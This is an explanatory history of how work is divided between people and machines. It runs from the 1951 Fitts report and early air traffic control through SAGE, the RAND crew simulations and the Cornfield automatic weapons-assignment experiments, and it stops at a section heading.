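# Dividing work between people and machines, from the 1951 Fitts list to the ironies of automation

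## What it means to divide work between people and machines

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a system's work go to people and which go to machines. Designers of airliner cockpits, reactor control rooms and air traffic control centers make that decision, deliberately or by default. Research on it belongs mainly to human factors, the field that studies how people perform inside technical systems and how to design those systems around them. The research is usually dated from 1951, when ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the US government on the future of air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) told engineers that the choice to build any piece of equipment depends on how they answer the question "What should men do and what should machines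 do?"

Air traffic control around 1950 is still a good example for learning the vocabulary, because its equipment was simple enough to follow step by step.

### Guiding an aircraft around 1950

A pilot who wanted to fly between two American cities in bad weather filed a flight plan, often through an airline dispatcher, who telephoned it to a regional control center. An assistant controller copied it down. When the pilot asked for clearance to leave, the controller for that stretch of airway compared the route with every other flight he knew of, and often walked across the room to ask a colleague which altitudes were free. He wrote the clearance on a flight progress strip, a slip of paper kept on a board in the column for the first radio fix (a known point along the route). Each time the pilot passed a fix, he radioed his position and the time to a ground station, whose staff telephoned the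 center. The controller then noted the new time and moved the strip one column along. From the strips he estimated where each aircraft would be fifteen minutes later.

Much of the delay came from relaying messages. AVweb's *ATC History* dates direct radio between pilots and centers to 1949, but in 1950 Fitts and his group found that most centers still had no such link. Of the 35 center controllers they interviewed, 26 asked for one. Controllers also said they commonly waited four minutes to reach another center.

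Radar had begun to change controllers' work near a few airports. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, the forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began testing wartime landing radars in 1947. According to the FAA's *When Radar Came to Town*, each radar trailer had two scopes and a crew of two, compared with the military's crew of five. One controller watched an area about thirty miles around the airport and gave pilots headings and altitudes. The other watched an enlarged picture of the last seven to ten miles and talked the pilot down, correcting his heading and rate of descent. Controllers at LaGuardia reported that the radar helped triple the landing rate to fifteen aircraft an hour, though no controlled comparison supports this figure.

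A dot on these scopes showed an aircraft's direction and distance but not which flight it was, so the controller had to identify the flight himself. By 1955, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control*, controllers at the Washington center had a radar picture on a horizontal surface and pushed plastic markers called "shrimp boats" across it, one for each aircraft.

### Function, operator, automation

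A *function* is something a system has to get done, described without saying who or what does it. Knowing where each aircraft is, choosing its altitude and telling the pilot are all functions of air traffic control. Keeping a current record of positions is also a function, and moving a paper strip along a board is only one way to do it. Fitts and colleagues thought designers very easily confused a function with the means of carrying it out, and needed to look past the existing equipment to the problem it was there to solve. An engineer who starts from the strips will look for a faster way to move them, while one who starts from the function may notice that with good enough radar the controller no longer needs most of the position reports on the strips.

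An *operator* is the person inside a system who runs it, supervises it or corrects it. The controller is an operator, and so is the pilot. (The usage was looser in 1951: one appendix to the Fitts report lets "operator" mean a man, a machine or a pair of the two. Here it always means a person.)

*Automation* means having a machine carry out a function that a person did before or could do. It comes in degrees. Fitts and colleagues described four possible futures for air traffic control. The first had no human operators. In the second, control was automatic and a person monitored it. In the third, control was mostly automatic, but people kept certain critical functions. In the fourth, people did most of the critical work, helped by better displays and computers. Radar as controllers used it in 1950 was close to the fourth, since it found positions automatically and left the controller to interpret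 them.

Radar also shows that automation can add functions as well as take them over. A pilot's radio report gave his flight number and position together. Radar gave the position sooner and more often but without the flight number, so somebody now had to match dots to flights, a job that hardly existed when pilots reported their positions by voice.

### Function allocation, static and dynamic

*Function allocation* is deciding which of a system's functions people perform and which machines perform. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff review how reactor designers make this decision, includes an aim in its definition, which is "to take advantage of the unique strengths and minimize the weaknesses of each agent". Its flow chart, though, begins with safety. If safety requires complete automation and engineers can achieve it, there is nothing left to allocate. Otherwise, designers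 can automate whatever they are able to, decide first what people must do and automate the rest, automate only what machines do best, or automate nothing. Automating whatever is possible and leaving the rest to the operator is called *leftover allocation*, and designers can do it without considering what people are good at.

In 1950, Fitts's group asked 35 center controllers which operations machines could do at least as well as people. Eighteen named posting flight information, 16 named calculating and estimating, and only one named warning of collisions. They did not think anyone could mechanize planning and decisions. Almost half of the 25 tower controllers could think of nothing in the tower that a machine should take over. The controllers were giving opinions about their own jobs, but they knew the work better than anyone else did.

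Moving a function can also move authority. Airline pilots at first resisted the landing radars. Some would take advice from a radar controller but not instructions, and Stan Seltzer, then chief controller at Washington National Airport, remembered pilots insisting that "no controller is gonna put his hands on my throttles". Fitts and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for such disputes: other things being equal, the person with the best information should decide. The pilots had reason to worry about that rule, because radar gave controllers on the ground better information about nearby traffic than pilots had in the cockpit.

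An allocation is *static* when designers fix it in advance and *dynamic* when it changes while the system runs. In a 1950 control center, the allocation between people and machines was static, and a controller posted his strips by hand whether traffic was light or heavy. The controllers divided work among themselves more flexibly. When one fell behind, his senior would take over some of the walking and telephoning.

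Dynamic allocation between person and machine came later, when computers began to write labels beside the dots on the scope. According to Time's *Aviation*, a magazine report on crowded airspace, controllers switched off an early version of these labels in heavy traffic because the data cluttered the screen, and went back to pushing shrimp boats by hand. The machine did less as the controllers got busier, not more as one might expect, because the labels took more attention than they saved. The controllers were able to switch the labels off, and who has that power is also part of how the work is divided.

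### How wartime research produced human factors

For most of the early twentieth century, industrial psychologists selected and trained workers to suit whatever machines their employers had bought. This approach worked less well in the Second World War, when even carefully chosen and trained crews kept making mistakes with military equipment. Roscoe (1997) describes the best-known case in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, a history he wrote largely from memory. In 1943 the US Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist, why pilots of certain aircraft so often raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side and looked nearly identical. Pilots stopped confusing them once one had a small rubber wheel on its end and the other had a wedge. At Johns Hopkins University, psychologists ran a simple radar system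 for several days with different combinations of radars, simulated targets and operators. They expected the operators to account for most of the day-to-day error, but the largest source was whether the radar had stayed on standby the night before. In England, a Cambridge group under Frederic Bartlett studied manual control and vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals. By the end of the war the US Army Air Forces had a Psychology Branch of 56 people at Wright Field in Ohio, led by Fitts. This work grew into a discipline that its members called human engineering or engineering psychology, and that most people now call human factors. Its researchers had shown that a machine's design could cause what looked like human error, which led naturally to the question of which jobs people should have been given in the first place. Roscoe puts the distribution of functions among people and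 machines first among the field's concerns, and Chapanis co-wrote the 1951 report with nine others.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

The obvious way to allocate a function is to give it to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. The better performer has an *absolute advantage* in that function. The Fitts list, eleven statements from 1951 on what people and machines each do better, compares the two this way, one ability at a time.

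Economists use a different comparison to explain trade between countries, and it applies equally to a control room. A party has a *comparative advantage* in a task when it gives up less other work to do that task than the other party would. It can have one even if it is worse than the other party at every task.

Two of the jobs in a radar room are tracking, which means following where an aircraft goes, and identifying, which means working out which flight a dot on the scope belongs to. Suppose one machine and one person can each divide an hour between these jobs as they like. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

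| In one hour | Aircraft tracked, if it is the only job | Aircraft identified, if it is the only job | Tracks given up per identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The machine is ten times better than the person at tracking and twice as good at identifying, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But the best division of work also depends on how much tracking each gives up to identify an aircraft. In an hour, the machine can identify ten aircraft or track 100, so it gives up tracking ten aircraft for each one it identifies. The person gives up tracking only two.

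Now suppose that five identifications are needed in the hour. If the machine makes them, it uses half its hour and tracks 50 aircraft in the other half. The person tracks 10, for a total of 60. If the person makes the identifications instead, they take the person's whole hour and the machine tracks 100 aircraft, 40 more than the previous total. If more than five identifications are needed, the machine has to make the extra ones, but the person should still spend the full hour making identifications.

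The example assumes that a person's identification is exactly as reliable as a machine's, and it leaves out wages and the time needed to switch tasks and hand work over. Fitts and colleagues also set costs aside, though they noted that for any fixed budget there is probably one mix of people and machines that gets the most out of it. Most importantly, the calculation depends on machine time being scarce. If another machine costs almost nothing, nobody has to choose between uses of the existing one.

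Who should do which job also depends on how many tracks the machine gives up for each identification, and improving the machine can raise or lower that number. If a better radar lets the machine track 1,000 aircraft an hour instead of 100 and its identification rate stays the same, it gives up 100 tracks for each identification, and the case for leaving identification to the person gets stronger. If it still tracks 100 but learns to identify 100 an hour instead of 10, it gives up only one track for each identification. The person still gives up two tracks, so they should now swap jobs.

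In American air traffic control, machines took over identifying aircraft. The FAA combined radar, beacons aboard the aircraft and computers to show each flight's identity and altitude beside its dot on the scope. By August 1975 it had done this at every en route center and at 61 of the busiest airports. Controllers kept planning and making decisions instead of switching to tracking dots. An example with only two jobs, identifying and tracking, leaves out that work.

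### When the machines improve

Any division of work assumes some level of machine ability, and Fitts and colleagues warned in their own comparison that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". What people can do also changes, partly because of how their work is arranged. In 1950 most centers had recently installed progress boards that put the controller and his assistant on opposite sides, so the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Two chief controllers told the group that they had no assistant ready for promotion, although some assistants had been in the job for more than two years.

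As machines changed, others took up the problem, including the builders of SAGE, the US air defense computer system that entered service in 1958. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about partnership between people and computers, and in 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked degrees of automation on a scale. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can harm the operators it relies on. They were all concerned with what happens to a division of labor, and to the people who learned their jobs within it, when the machines get better.

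## The 1951 Fitts report and its eleven statements

The Air Navigation Development Board planned new navigation and traffic control equipment for the US government, and it wanted to know what research to support on the people who would use it. In December 1949, Fitts began discussing a study of this question with Morris Viteles, who chaired the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology. The Board paid for the study, and full-scale work began in June 1950.

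Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine others. Alphonse Chapanis, W. R. Garner and J. W. Gebhard came from Johns Hopkins, R. H. Henneman from Virginia, W. E. Kappauf from Princeton, E. B. Newman from Harvard and A. C. Williams Jr. from Illinois. F. C. Frick and W. F. Grether worked in Air Force laboratories. The group met through the summer, spent ten days in late August planning and writing a first draft, and then revised it three times, partly in response to comments from more than 25 outside experts. Fitts wrote in the preface that the ten did not want to credit chapters to individuals and did not think it possible, so the list that carries his name is the work of all ten.

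Viteles sent the 84-page report to the Board in March 1951. Most of it concerns displays, cockpit windows, voice radio and research methods. The eleven statements appear in the third of its nine chapters, which is seven pages long. Fitts and colleagues needed them because they could not plan research on future controllers and pilots without some idea of what those people would be doing.

### The eleven statements

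That chapter's summary, on page 10, lists six abilities in which people "appear to surpass present-day machines" and five in which machines appear to surpass people. The table follows its wording closely.

| Who does better | Ability to ... | In other words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | detect small amounts of visual or acoustic energy | see a dim light, hear a faint sound |
| People | perceive patterns of light or sound | recognize a thing from a new angle or in new light |
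| People | improvise and use flexible procedures | find another way when the usual one fails |
| People | store very large amounts of information for long periods, and recall what is relevant when it is needed | draw on years of experience selectively |
| People | reason inductively | form a general principle from many observations |
| People | exercise judgment | settle a case that resembles earlier ones without matching any |
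| Machines | respond quickly to control signals, and apply great force smoothly and precisely | act fast, push hard |
| Machines | perform repetitive, routine tasks | do the thousandth one like the first |
| Machines | store information briefly and then erase it completely | hold a figure for one job, then clear it |
| Machines | reason deductively, including computation | work out what follows from rules already supplied |
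| Machines | handle highly complex operations | do many different things at once |

The number eleven is somewhat arbitrary. The body of the chapter covers the same material under ten headings, because judgment and selective recall share one. The summary at the front of the report has twelve items, with speed and power counted separately and "memory" in place of the judgment item on page 10. The ten psychologists evidently did not regard the list as precise. The nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", dates only from 1970, according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

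### The evidence behind them

Fitts and colleagues admitted that their information was fairly complete on some points but "little better than informed opinions" on others. Their evidence was strongest on the senses. The eye can detect a match flaring fifteen miles away on a dark night, and it can pick out a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile away. At low energies the ear outperformed any microphone of the time.

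People also react slowly. Even in ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal. The report cites a 1947 study in which J. L. Milton and others blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. The test was harsh, but a pilot coming out of cloud may face something like it.

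Fitts and colleagues judged machines better at brief storage because people who try to remember many similar items begin to confuse them, an effect psychologists called retroactive inhibition. A controller works all day with altitudes and times that look alike, and cannot erase the last set before taking in the next. This claim probably looks the oddest today, since people seem able to remember a single number for a minute. For long-term storage, Fitts and colleagues thought that the capacity of one brain probably far exceeded that of all the computing machinery yet built, though they based this on theory and had not measured it.

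On doing many things at once, the Fitts report argued that a person thinking hard is "essentially a one-channel computer". Work by R. E. Taubman gives this some support. Taubman's listeners could hear twenty bursts of sound a second as separate pulses, but they could not count even five accurately unless the bursts were about an eighth of a second apart. Since the ear could separate the faster bursts, the limit on counting had to lie in later processing.

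The evidence is thinnest for improvisation, induction and judgment. To show how flexible people are, the group invited readers to think of all the ways someone could have written the paragraph in front of them. Their example of induction was the idea from which Einstein's theory began. They argued against machines for both induction and judgment on the grounds that nobody had yet built one that could do either. These statements therefore described the engineering of 1951 as much as people, and progress in engineering could overturn them, but not the figures for the eye.

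### Dividing the work by the list

Fitts and colleagues observed that a decision to develop a machine for some operation usually implies a prior decision that the machine can do it "better, faster, or more reliably than a man". They did not set out a procedure, but one follows easily from this observation. The designer breaks the system's work into functions, asks which abilities each function requires and whether people or machines have more of them, and assigns the function to the better performer. De Winter and Dodou describe this as the literal reading of the list. Four functions from air traffic control show what happens when a designer applies this method.

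A distant aircraft appears on a radar scope as a dim spot among clutter. Noticing it takes sensitivity to weak light and skill at seeing patterns, both human strengths on the list, so the operator does this. But the eye cannot respond to the radio echo itself, and Fitts and colleagues pointed out that engineers can build machines to pick up energy outside the range of human senses. The designer has divided one function into two, giving reception to the radar set and detection on the screen to the operator, and the list offers no guidance on where to make such divisions.

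An aircraft's position, its speed and the wind determine when it will reach the next fix. Calculating that time is deduction, so the task goes to the machine. The result will only be as accurate as the figures used. Fitts had seen flights stray from schedule during the Berlin airlift in 1948, when pilots who took off three or four minutes apart could not keep that spacing along the air corridors.

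Suppose two flights are due over the same fix at the same altitude at nearly the same time. A machine is better at finding the conflict, because that means comparing every pair of flights against a fixed rule. Deciding which flight should move takes judgment, since one may be short of fuel and the other might pick up ice at the free altitude, so that part goes to the person. Again the designer has to split the function of resolving a conflict before applying the list.

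*Handling an emergency.* When an aircraft loses an engine or its radio goes dead, the list clearly favors the person, because the work takes both flexibility and judgment. Fitts and colleagues described such a case, in which an experienced controller meets an emergency he has never seen before and draws on similar ones he has handled or only heard about.

Each of the four assignments is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the controller in a poor position. The machine now keeps track of where every flight will be and checks whether any two will meet, while the controller waits for a dim spot, a warning or a disaster. When a disaster comes, he has to deal with it using knowledge of the traffic that he has had no reason to keep up to date. The method does not reveal this problem because it is applied to one function at a time.

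### What the comparison leaves out

The list compares absolute advantage only and ignores what else the person or the machine could have been doing. It also leaves out money, although Fitts and colleagues named several costs that a designer should weigh, not all of which favor machines. Automatic equipment would not eliminate human error, because technicians must maintain and calibrate it, and a calibration mistake can do as much damage as a mistake by someone working by hand. Controllers' working lives were another consideration. Many controllers said that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job and that there were few posts to move on to.

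The list also leaves out the links between functions, as the emergency shows, and the quality of the job that the leftover functions make up. The psychologist Thomas Gordon, one of the report's reviewers, raised a related worry, which Viteles quoted in the foreword. Gordon warned human engineers against modeling people purely as machines, because a person's output, unlike a machine's, does not depend only on the information that comes in. Morale, fatigue and boredom affect how well someone detects a faint echo, but the list treats that ability as fixed.

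De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broad theory of what engineers automate, but accept that it does not model motivation, learning, differences between individuals or the pace of technical change. They also relay the objection that the list gives no guidance on functions that people and machines perform equally well, or that neither performs well.

### The four roles and the warning about monitoring

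The pages around the list contain much of what it leaves out. De Winter and Dodou cite the engineer Thomas Sheridan's complaint that many of his colleagues took the eleven statements "as a kind of gospel", a view that is hard to hold after reading the chapter from the beginning. Fitts later regretted making a list. Its claims applied only to the machines of the time. The report includes an admission that nobody could foresee future machines, and the summary on page 10 compares people only with "present-day" ones.

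The chapter discusses whole jobs before single abilities. The four possible futures for air traffic control give the operator roles ranging from none to most of the critical work. Fitts and colleagues considered how the choice among them would change the research. With no operators, human engineering would deal only with production and maintenance. If people monitored automatic equipment and took over in an emergency, psychologists would have to find out how well people can monitor. If people kept certain critical functions, research would center on reasoning, planning and decisions.

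They did not pick one of the four, and said that they did not consider all four equally feasible or desirable. Most of the research they proposed would be useful whichever way the system developed. But they did argue against automatic control with a human monitor, and at more length than they gave to any statement on the list.

The group reasoned that the monitor is there to take over critical functions when the equipment fails. To decide sensibly at that moment, he has to understand the current traffic and what it was shortly before. He cannot know when a failure will come, so he has to stay alert and informed all the time. But long stretches with little to do make people inattentive and bored, and some fall asleep. On this point the group cited experiments on prolonged watching by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. It therefore called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations"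 for keeping someone alert. An alarm would not solve the problem, since a person who is suddenly alerted may still react badly.

From this they drew two rules for designers. Human tasks should provide activity, because activity keeps people alert and aware of the situation and helps them learn and stay proficient. Human tasks should also be interesting in themselves, although the group admitted that there was no simple recipe for this. A designer who follows the activity rule may have to leave the operator some work that a machine would do better, which does not follow from the eleven statements.

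They also proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people. They wanted equipment to make it impossible for anyone, in the air or on the ground, to break a basic safety rule, such as the one against putting two aircraft in the same block of space. Railroads had long worked along these lines, with people moving the traffic and mostly automatic machinery guarding against collisions. Air traffic control had a modest interlock of a similar kind, which showed towers and centers the same panel of lights so that both could see which altitudes in the holding stack were free. Of the 35 center controllers interviewed, 17 asked for mechanical interlocks.

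Fitts and his colleagues wrote that present knowledge supported their conclusion that tasks should provide activity well. A few pages later, however, they presented the claim that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment as a hypothesis that needed testing, perhaps by surveys of power plants and military lookout posts. They conceded that men already monitored electrical substations, and that in special cases a person might even be a more dependable monitor than a machine. In the foreword, Viteles wrote that not everyone would agree with this part of the report and that research could settle the question. Mackworth's evidence concerned people searching for signals over long periods. Nobody had yet shown how well a controller would take over from an automatic traffic system, because no such system existed.

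The group was even more tentative about overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely when disasters brought a flood of calls, and informed opinion held that human switchboard operators would have got at least some of them through. The group thought that people might cope better than machines under stress, but called any general rule "highly problematical" and suggested checking the records of automatic equipment in wartime and in floods. If the group was right, an operator who handled fewer aircraft than a machine on ordinary days could still be worth keeping for the days when the machine was overloaded.

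### The autopilot

Fitts and colleagues included a short paragraph on maintaining skills among the issues that the report did not deal with directly. They wrote that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his ability to fly by hand, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose his skill at landing manually. Training would then have to make up for the loss, particularly for emergencies. They offered no data to support these examples.

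Loss of skill bears directly on the list. According to the list, the autopilot should fly the aircraft because it reacts faster than the pilot and does not tire of routine, and the pilot should deal with whatever goes wrong because people are better at improvising. But some problems will require him to fly by hand, and his ability to do that depends on how often he has done it. The comparison assumes that his skill will stay the same after the machine takes over the flying. Fitts and colleagues wanted designers to consider loss of skill when judging equipment, so an autopilot that flew perfectly could still count as a poor design.

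## SAGE air defense: who did what, the operators or the computer

When the Fitts report came out in March 1951, the US Air Force was already asking civilian organizations to help it improve the country's air defenses. Studies of digital computers in the same period led to SAGE, the Semiautomatic Ground Environment, a network of radars, telephone lines and computers for finding enemy bombers and steering fighters or missiles to them. Its builders had to decide which jobs people would keep, given what the machines of the 1950s could do.

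Before SAGE, people did nearly all the work of air defense. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), a manual for the SAGE computers, detection, evaluation and interception had depended completely on human operators, and since the Second World War aircraft had become too fast for them. A bomber at 500 knots covers 25 nautical miles in three minutes, so if its position took three minutes to reach the controller's map, the map was off by 25 miles. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who had helped to develop the system, points out that to send a fighter sensibly, an officer had to know about the whole attack and how the fighters already in the air were doing. Crews were still handling that information much as they had during the war.

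### Following one unknown aircraft

The design called for about thirty direction centers, each responsible for one geographic sector. The Boston sector reached from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea, and its center was at Stewart Air Force Base in New York. More than 100 officers and airmen worked in a center, most of them at consoles wired directly to the computer. The computing system had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and ran a program of 75,000 instructions. Each center had two identical computers because the system had to work around the clock, but only one ran the air defense at a time.

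Suppose an aircraft approached Boston from the Atlantic. A picket ship (stationed offshore as a lookout), a radar aircraft or a "Texas tower" (a radar platform standing in the sea) might detect it first, and long-range radars would pick it up as it came closer. The long-range radars sent their returns to the center automatically, as digital pulses over telephone lines. Ships and aircraft reported by teletype or voice, and someone had to punch the voice reports onto cards or key them in.

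The computer converted the returns from many radars to a single frame of reference and worked out each aircraft's position and velocity, taking over the job of the people who had plotted aircraft by hand. It ran each of its routines at least once a minute, and many of them every few seconds. An operator in the air surveillance room watched a 19-inch screen that could show finished tracks or radar data and refreshed every two and a half seconds. He could ask for other displays through his console, and the computer could force very urgent ones onto his screen.

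The next step was to identify the aircraft. Many aircraft needed no human attention at this point. Those with Mark X equipment, which answered a radar signal with a code, identified themselves automatically. For flights that had filed flight plans, the computer continuously compared the plans with the radar returns and notified the staff whenever a flight left its assigned course. Aircraft entering the coastal area also had to keep to set corridors and identify themselves with prearranged words and maneuvers. If the aircraft off Boston did none of these things, an operator in the identification room had to judge whether it was a lost airliner or a bomber.

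If he judged it hostile, the weapons room took over. Air bases reported to the center what they had ready, and the computer kept count of the weapons already committed. An officer in the weapons room could call up predicted interception points on his screen, the places where a fighter could be expected to meet the target. He decided which weapon to commit and entered his decision by pressing keys. If the computer rejected the entry, a four-inch tube on the console could show him why.

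Once the fighter had taken off, the computer calculated its course toward the target and later helped direct it back to base. Some fighters received these instructions over a data link. For others, an operator did the link's job by reading the computer's figures to the pilot by radio. If the target flew out of the sector, the computer sent its track to the neighboring center.

Information in a direction center flowed mostly from the computer to the people. The computer could generate more than 100,000 bits a second for the displays. All the keyboards together held a little over 4,000 bits, which the computer collected every several seconds. These figures exaggerate the difference because much of the display output only repeated the previous picture, but operators evidently read far more than they entered.

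The division of work between the operators and the computer was also static. The designers tied the program to a clock, so each routine ran at a fixed interval however many aircraft were in the sky. In light traffic the computer often waited for the next routine. It did not take over more of the operators' judgments during this spare time or when the operators were busy.

### Abilities or leftovers

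Everett and colleagues wrote that after automation "many tasks remain which are better performed by the man". One reason was that operators could recognize certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than "any of our present computers". The other was that officers had to make tactical judgments, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. Both claims closely resemble statements on the 1951 Fitts list, which also limited its comparison to "present-day machines". The resemblance does not show that the designers worked from the list, since anyone who programmed computers in the 1950s knew how badly they handled patterns.

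Everett and colleagues also listed reading out steering instructions over the radio as a task for people, although people are no better than a data link at passing on numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, they explained that the system used voice telephone wherever a high degree of automation was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. This is leftover allocation, with automation limited by cost as well as by what was technically possible.

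Operators and the computer shared the work of identifying aircraft. The operator's judgment was better than the computer's when an aircraft fitted no known category, but he received those cases because the automatic checks had not settled them. His share of the work would therefore shrink as more planes acquired transponders, even if nobody thought people had become worse at identifying aircraft.

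The limits of 1950s machines seem to have decided which functions SAGE's operators kept, but the designers worked hard to make those functions possible to perform. They gave each operator a display suited to his duties, chosen from about 200 types, and considered this filtering as important an advantage of the computer as its ability to store a complete picture of the sector. J. C. R. Licklider, writing in 1960, was harsher about "semi-automatic" systems, which he described as attempts at full automation that had fallen short.

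Comparisons of human and machine ability may explain only part of why the Air Force wanted a computer. Earnest (1989), in *SAGE-BOMARC risks*, a message to an online forum on computer hazards, recalled that SAGE had a second purpose, which was to counter the political threat from Nike, a rival system that the Army was developing. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, is also skeptical of histories that present digital computing simply as a rational response to Soviet bombers. The title refers to a theory in the sociology of organizations that institutions often have solutions ready and attach them to whatever problems come up. If that happened here, engineers were dividing work between operators and a computer that the Air Force had partly wanted for other reasons. The resulting division could still have been a good one, but it would be less likely that anyone began by listing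 the functions and asking who should perform each.

### Was it the first?

Earnest called SAGE the first large real-time computer system, meaning one that had to keep up with events as they happened. It was probably not the first engineered division of labor between people and machines, since the control rooms of the Second World War came earlier. In the operations rooms of Britain's Fighter Command in 1940, radar detected aircraft, plotters moved counters across a map table as reports came in by telephone, and a controller ordered squadrons into the air. People had designed this arrangement too, and it left nearly everything after detection to human operators.

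In SAGE the computer took over remembering where aircraft were and calculating where they would be next. In a manual room, many people had done this in their heads and on a table. The SAGE operator judged a situation that a program had already assembled and filtered. This made him dependent on the machine in a new way, since he would have trouble noticing an aircraft that the program had left out.

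A laboratory at the University of Illinois was also developing a naval air defense system, based on a proposal made in 1953, the year SAGE's developers tested an early version of their system on Cape Cod. The Illinois group later automated some of the judgments that SAGE left to officers.

### The RAND crews

While engineers were working on SAGE, psychologists studied crews who still did air defense by hand. Between 1952 and 1954 the Systems Research Laboratory of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, built a simulated radar station and observed four crews as they defended it against imaginary attacks. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* concluded that a complex system performs as its owners want only if they design and manage it for flexibility, which means making use of people's ability to learn. The researchers thought of a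 crew as something like an organism that adapts to its surroundings by finding better ways to use what it has.

This conclusion does not fit easily with a list of fixed abilities. If a crew can reorganize its work as it gains experience, then what people can do in a system depends on how much freedom the designers leave them, and measuring it on the first day will give too low a result.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The study had only four crews, and the researchers described it as a story of mistakes and changes of method. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study of the experiments, adds that the psychologists struggled to keep their distance from the crews because the simulation required them to intervene constantly. This makes it hard to separate what the crews learned by themselves from the effects of the experimenters' management.

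The experiments still influenced SAGE in practice. The System Development Corporation, formerly a division of RAND, turned their training principles into a training program and also helped prepare SAGE's master computer program. Direction centers had rooms for training and simulation, and the computer could take simulated inputs from magnetic tape.

### Cornfield: handing tactics to the computer

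The Illinois system, Cornfield, was meant for a fleet at sea. One computer tracked aircraft using data from two radar sites. A second, the general-purpose machine Illiac, evaluated threats, assigned weapons and issued steering instructions. *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program* (Murray, 1957) describes how the first control program chose a weapon. When a target's threat number reached a set threshold, Illiac searched all available weapons and kept the best of each of four types: fighters already on patrol, fighters on the carrier's deck, long-range missiles and guns. It then chose among the four by calculating a figure of merit for each from a weight for that type of weapon and the weapon's distance from the target.

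People set the weights beforehand. Murray worked them out with geometry, for example by asking how far to one side of a bomber's path a patrolling fighter could be and still be a better choice than a fighter waiting on deck. An engineer was therefore making the officer's tactical judgments in advance, for a whole class of situations, and with little expert advice, because people working in this field could rarely count on help from experienced tacticians.

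During the battle, people had one task, which was to tell Illiac when a fighter missed its target. The control staff learned of the miss from the fighter, changed the fighter's mission from intercepting back to patrolling, and reset the target's threat number to the threshold, which made Illiac choose again. In SAGE, by contrast, the computer gathered the facts and officers decided on weapons.

Murray acknowledged that such a program is hard to score. The outcome of a war game depends on chance and on how well everyone carried out their orders, as well as on the quality of the tactics. The problem is also circular, because someone who knew exactly what good tactics were, and could therefore write a perfect test, could also write a perfect program. Murray's approach was to write a reasonable program, find situations in which it did badly, and write a better one. The first program was so simple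 that he could predict its decisions on paper.

In 1958 the laboratory next tested the Cornfield program with varying degrees of human intervention, including none, in an experiment named ARTFUL. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960), which reported on later work, summarized ARTFUL's result as generally very good performance, whether the system ran automatically or with some human intervention.

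ARTFUL was probably too easy a test to rank the different arrangements. Its "heavy load" script, a prepared sequence of attacking aircraft, had 22 targets in fifty minutes, and only ten of them would reach the protected area if nobody stopped them. Sinaiko and Shpiner used the same script two years later as their light load. All the targets also gave strong signals with no background noise, so operators could not show the ability to detect faint or cluttered echoes that the Fitts list credits to people. Fitts's group had guessed that people might cope better than machines when a system was overloaded, but ARTFUL probably did not load the system heavily enough to find out. The result does show that a simple program could assign weapons in a moderately busy battle with clear signals without obvious harm, which officers in 1951 would hardly have taken for granted.

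Sinaiko and Shpiner followed up with nearly 300 runs, with no human intervention allowed. Cornfield had to defend an area twenty miles across with three to six interceptors, against 22, 29 or 37 targets. They compared two strategies. In one, all the interceptors waited on a circle thirty miles from the center. In the other, the program kept one over the center and used it only if it could shoot down a target within twenty miles. The table gives the average number of raids that reached the protected area in a run.

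| Strategy | 3 interceptors | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on the circle | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| One held back over the center | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With three interceptors, changing one rule prevented most of the bombings, but the system shot down fewer targets overall. The targets it no longer shot down were mainly ones that were not heading for the protected area. Whether this was an improvement depends on what the defenders cared about, which the computer could not decide for them. So people made the most important decision in these runs before the battle started.

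The results were very different in a harder test, in which the experimenters sent sixty targets in thirty minutes, all aimed at the protected area, against six interceptors. An average of about 19 got through. There were no matching runs with operators, so nobody knows whether people would have stopped any of the 19 or only interfered. Sinaiko and Shpiner found that four automatic runs gave about the same averages as ten, but they warned that four might be too few with human operators, because learning, boredom, fatigue and motivation would probably make performance vary more from run to run.

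In the early runs of this series, laboratory staff "flew" the simulated interceptors by following Illiac's steering commands. The experimenters later replaced the equipment the staff used with automatically generated interceptors, which were more reliable. Because the staff only followed commands, their job was the easiest to automate.

### How well SAGE worked, and what came after it

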